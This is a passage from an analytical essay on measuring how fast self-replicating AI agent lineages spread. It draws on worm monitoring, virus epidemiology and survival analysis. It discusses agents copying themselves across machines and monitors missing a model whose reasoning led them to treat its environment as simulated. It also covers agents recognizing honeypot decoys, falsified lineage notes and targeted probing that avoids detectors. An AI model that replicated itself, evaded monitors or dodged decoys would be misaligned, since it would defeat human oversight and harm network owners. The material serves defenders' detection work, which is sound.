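If c rises from 1 to 3 over the fortnight, most of the apparent advantage is an artifact. Even if investigators knew both values of c exactly, the interval for s would run from −0.021 to 0.057, so they couldn't be sure whether s was positive or negative. Catching more copies would narrow the interval but leave the bias in place because, as Wohl and colleagues note, even analyzing every available sample can't correct a bias in how the samples were obtained.

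A better detector of copying attempts could cause such a change. It would lower the true s by removing more high-drive copies, but raise the measured slope by putting more of them in the sample. A variant's share could therefore appear to rise quickly just as it began to fall.

Anthropic's incident review shows how much a count can depend on the amount of searching. The first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan flagged, and the search found no further cases as severe as the four.

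The count of known incidents rose by a third in August because of an event in January. Someone who plotted incidents by date of discovery would have seen an increase that never happened. The rate per transcript is no more reliable: it fell from one in 47,000 to one in 120 million, mainly because the wider search took in so many transcripts with little chance of containing an incident. (None of the models copied itself, so the review can't provide a value of c for replication.)

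Detection can also depend on how an agent reasons. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they caught two of the three main incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5, whose reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. If a lineage's reasoning habits make it harder to catch, switching to such monitors would change c.

Investigators could estimate c by auditing randomly chosen machines. Suppose an audit on day 14 finds 80 copies, 10 of them high-drive. The odds that a copy is high-drive are then 10/70, a third of the odds among copies caught through alarms, so c is about 3. But the 95% interval for c is 1.4 to 6.2, and if one machine in 1,000 hosts a copy, finding 80 copies requires inspecting about 80,000 machines.

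Without an audit, investigators can still calculate how much c would have to change to explain the result. In the example, c would have to rise 3.9-fold in two weeks to account for the whole slope. Changes in c affect a longer series less, since a tripling over eight weeks adds only 0.02 a day to the slope.

The bias toward catching high-drive copies is useful to defenders who only want to know whether such copies exist. If 2% of copies are high-drive and all copies are equally easy to catch, defenders need 149 captures for a 95% chance of including at least one high-drive copy. If high-drive copies are three times as easy to catch, 51 captures are enough.

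Estimates of s from family trees depend less on which agents get caught. Volz and Didelot (2026), in *Quantifying the predictability of evolution by analysis of coalescent rate variation*, compare how often lineages alive at the same time branch. In simulations, they sampled a variant with no advantage at two to ten times the normal rate. Above twice the normal rate, the method detected a spurious difference, but it stayed small and disappeared when they reweighted the samples.

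They also applied the method to gonorrhea samples collected up to 2013, when under 1% of infections were resistant to the antibiotic azithromycin. The method identified a resistant lineage as fast-growing, and resistance reached about 5% by 2017. To build such a tree for agents, investigators would need something that changes from one generation to the next, such as notes that each copy adds to, and the tree would be wrong if those notes were falsified.

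### Early worm monitoring

Researchers faced a similar counting problem with the internet worms of the early 2000s. *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) proposed two kinds of monitor. Inbound monitors record probes sent to unused addresses, so they can track an outbreak across the whole internet, but they catch few of any one machine's probes. Outbound monitors sit at the edge of a network and record most of what an infected machine inside it sends, so they can measure how many times it tries to spread.

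Inbound monitors detect infected machines after a delay, so the number detected is not proportional to the number infected. In one simulation of the Code Red worm, each infected machine sent an average of 358 probes a minute to random addresses, and the monitors covered about 131,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses. An infected machine would go undetected for an average of about an hour and a half, during which the outbreak would grow about 15-fold in its early phase.

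Zou and colleagues corrected the count by estimating the number of unseen machines from how fast new ones appeared. The corrected count matched the true one well until late in the outbreak, when many of the machines still unseen probed slowly. With an eighth as many monitored addresses, the corrected count became very noisy.

A Kalman filter then estimated the worm's infection rate, updating the estimate with each new measurement. If the estimate settled at a positive value, the traffic came from a worm, not background noise. In the simulations, the estimate settled by the time 1–2% of vulnerable machines were infected.

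Estimates of s can also be biased if investigators keep a running list of every copy ever seen, because copies that probe slowly take longer to spot. Suppose the numbers of resident and high-drive copies stay constant, and monitors spot 1% of unseen residents and 3% of unseen high-drive copies per day. After one day, the list overrepresents high-drive copies by a factor of about 3. After 100 days, it contains 95% of them and 63% of the residents, so the factor has dropped to 1.5. Investigators using the list would estimate s at about −0.007 a day when the true value is zero. They can avoid this by counting all the copies seen in each week, including those they had seen before.

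The correction wouldn't work well for AI agents, because it assumes that a worm probes addresses at random. An agent that chooses its targets might never probe an unused address.

### Clusters, releases and luck

The interval of 0.057 to 0.136 holds only if each capture is independent, but defenders who find one copy often find its relatives on the same network or account. If the 200 captures in each sample came in groups of five, all of one type, each sample would give as much information as 40 independent captures, and the interval would widen to between 0.008 and 0.185. The seven runs in the incidents that Anthropic reviewed were clustered in this way. Four were runs of the same exercise that attacked the same target, so the company counted four incidents rather than seven.

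A type can also gain share because someone keeps releasing it. Suppose 9,000 residents and 1,000 high-drive copies would both hold steady on their own, but someone releases 200 more high-drive copies a day. After two weeks the high-drive share is 30%, the same as in the example, although s is zero.

Virus researchers faced this problem in early 2020, when infected travelers were arriving in the United Kingdom. *Evaluating the Effects of SARS-CoV-2 Spike Mutation D614G on Transmissibility and Pathogenicity* reports an estimate of selection based only on clusters of related infections first detected in January or February, before arrivals increased sharply in March. Investigators of an agent outbreak could likewise count only lineages already present on day 0. They might recognize a newly released copy because it lacks the notes that other copies have accumulated.

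Sometimes a type spreads because its first copies happened to start in a place where it could spread easily. van Dorp and colleagues examined R.1, a COVID-19 variant that rose quickly in Japan. In a detailed model of the Japanese epidemic, its s was confidently above zero by early January 2021. But R.1 didn't spread widely in most other countries, and a model that combined the countries showed it at a disadvantage overall. van Dorp and colleagues suggest that it may have started in a town or group where the virus was already spreading fast. The narrow interval from Japan reflected the amount of data and didn't account for the chance that the variant had been lucky.

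Luck also affects spread under controlled conditions. Guan and colleagues' worm reached an average of 20.4 machines in a week, give or take 3.2. If two different lineages had reached 23.6 and 17.2 machines, an observer would have calculated an s of about 0.045 a day, yet identical agents can differ by that much. The best protection is to estimate s separately in several networks that the agents reached independently, because a real advantage should appear in most of them.

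### Changes in behavior and differences in ability

Classifying agents by their behavior, for example by calling any copy that makes more than 15 attempts a day high-drive, can give a misleading estimate of s, because agents can change their behavior without any change in what they inherit. If a newly published software flaw gives every agent more targets, the share of agents making more than 15 attempts a day might rise from 10% to 30% in two weeks. The calculation would again give 0.096 a day, although no lineage had grown faster than another.

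Counting copies by their inherited files avoids this error, but if copies rewrite the instructions in those files, a lineage that began as high-drive may contain many ordinary copies a month later. Investigators would need to retest recently captured copies and separate the spread of a lineage from changes within it, as the Price equation does.

A high-drive lineage may also have better debugging notes, which would make drive look more advantageous than it is. Suppose investigators measure each type's s against ordinary agents without notes:

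| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drive | 0 | 0.06 |
| High drive | 0.03 | 0.09 |

In these invented numbers, the stronger drive adds 0.03 a day with or without the notes. If every high-drive lineage had the notes and no ordinary lineage did, the field data would show only the combined 0.09. Investigators would have to swap the notes between captured agents in a sealed test to separate the two effects.

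### Estimating copying and losses separately

Decoy machines can help measure the copying rate, b, which can't be determined from the slope alone. A decoy has no legitimate users, so any visitor is suspect. If decoys make up 1% of the machines within reach and agents choose targets at random, 100 copies that each make ten attempts a day will produce about ten decoy visits a day. Dividing daily visits by the decoys' share of machines and by the number of copies gives the daily attempts per copy, a. Investigators need the chance of success, f, from another source, because a safe decoy doesn't let an agent copy itself onward.

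They also need to know which type is visiting. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes an early decoy system built to detect AI agents among ordinary attackers. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) also identify the agent's software in *Say Shibboleth*. Their decoys require a visitor to write short texts, such as a record of a planned change, before giving it what it wants. Using the writing style and any model name the visitor gave, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate test with four candidate harnesses, the programs that run a model's commands, they identified the right one in 92% of runs.

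Identifying an agent's model and harness doesn't reveal its drive to replicate. Two lineages can share both but have different instructions, so investigators would have to match decoy visits to captured copies. Matching errors shrink the estimate of s. If one copy in ten of each type were mislabeled, true high-drive shares of 10% and 30% would appear as 18% and 34%, and the measured s would be 0.061 a day instead of 0.096.

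Some agents can also recognize decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent identified open-source decoys 97% of the time with a specially written prompt and 19% without it. If the more careful lineage avoids decoys, its copies will seem to make fewer attempts than they do.

Survival analysis can estimate the loss rate, d. Each time copies disappear, the Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the estimated chance of survival so far by the fraction of copies then under observation that remain. Suppose 5 of 50 copies disappear on day 5, investigators lose access to the logs for another 5 on day 8, and 8 of the remaining 40 disappear on day 10. The estimated chance of surviving ten days is 45/50 × 32/40, or 72%. Treating the five unobserved copies as dead would give 64%.

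Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, used this method to study how long malware remained on the devices of 760 customers of a Dutch internet provider:

| Malware | Customers | Mean days | Median days | Still infected after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, which a restart removes | 107 | 19 | 1 | Almost none |
| Various Windows malware | 425 | 36 | 0 | About 10% |
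| QSnatch, which survives a restart | 228 | 108 | 76 | About 30% |

If infections were lost at a constant rate, their median duration would be about 69% of the mean. For Mirai that would be 13 days, but the observed median was one day. Many infections ended almost immediately and the rest lasted much longer, so a single value of d would describe them poorly. If agents showed the same pattern, investigators should compare whole survival curves, as Rodríguez and colleagues did with a standard statistical test.

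That study's method would need care if applied to agents. It timed each infection from when a monitoring organization first saw it, which leaves out any earlier time. The provider also considered a device clean once it stopped appearing in the daily reports. An agent that went quiet would be counted as gone, so the estimate of d would be too high for lineages that pause often.

Differences in d are hard to measure. If the resident loses 8% of its copies a day and the variant loses 10%, investigators need to follow each type for about 1,800 copy-days to tell the two rates apart, such as 180 copies for an average of ten days. If they remove a copy on sight, they also can't learn how long it would have lasted. Once they have s and the difference in d, they can add the two to get the difference in b.

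### After a change in defenses

An estimate of s applies to the conditions in which the copies were competing. Suppose the defenders in the first example introduced a new measure on day 7, and that 62 of 200 copies caught that day were high-drive. Then s was 0.20 a day in the first week and about −0.007 in the second. The fortnight's average of 0.096 describes neither week, and a forecast based on it would predict a takeover that had probably stalled. (The second week's interval, −0.07 to 0.05, is still too wide to settle the sign.)

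Even a defense that affects all types equally can reverse the sign of s if the types differ in generation time. Suppose a resident has a generation time of six days, a variant has one of five, and each makes three copies per lifetime. The variant then gains 0.037 per day on the resident, using the formula r = ln(R)/T. If new defenses cut both types to 0.7 copies per lifetime, both shrink, and the variant loses 0.012 per day relative to the resident because its shorter generations make it shrink faster. Blanquart and colleagues show that, for viruses in general, spreading early is an advantage in a growing epidemic and a disadvantage in a declining one.

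Researchers also compare s across periods of fast and slow spread to learn why one variant spreads faster than another. They used this method to estimate that people with the Alpha variant infected 54% more others than people with earlier strains did, with about the same timing. In their simulations, the method nearly always recovered an advantage in the number of infections, but recovered a difference in timing only with large samples and large changes in conditions.

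Investigators can re-estimate s over a moving window. *Analyzing and Modeling the Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Lineages BA.1 and BA.2* uses 21-day windows, which cover just over four generations of infection. For agents with a six-day generation time, the equivalent window would be about 25 days. If each estimate rests on two samples of fixed size, halving the window roughly doubles the width of the interval around the estimate, so a window short enough to catch a change in defenses may be too short to show whether s is positive or negative. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* describes a public system that tracks s for virus variants in this way, and reports that estimates shifted after British Columbia imposed a "circuit breaker" on March 30, 2021.

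A window shouldn't span a known change in defenses. Removals can lag behind the attempts that caused them, so the first days after a change may still reflect the old conditions. Investigators also need to re-estimate c after a change, because most measures that remove more copies also affect which copies are sampled.

Defenders could learn more by introducing a measure on a randomly chosen half of their networks first. Rodríguez and colleagues had something close to this by accident, because the internet provider was changing systems and sent some of its warnings late, regardless of the type of malware. The difference in s between the two halves over the same days would show the effect of the measure, separate from anything else that changed that week. If the measure also makes copies with a stronger drive to replicate easier to catch, defenders would need random audits in both halves to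 separate that effect from a real change in s.
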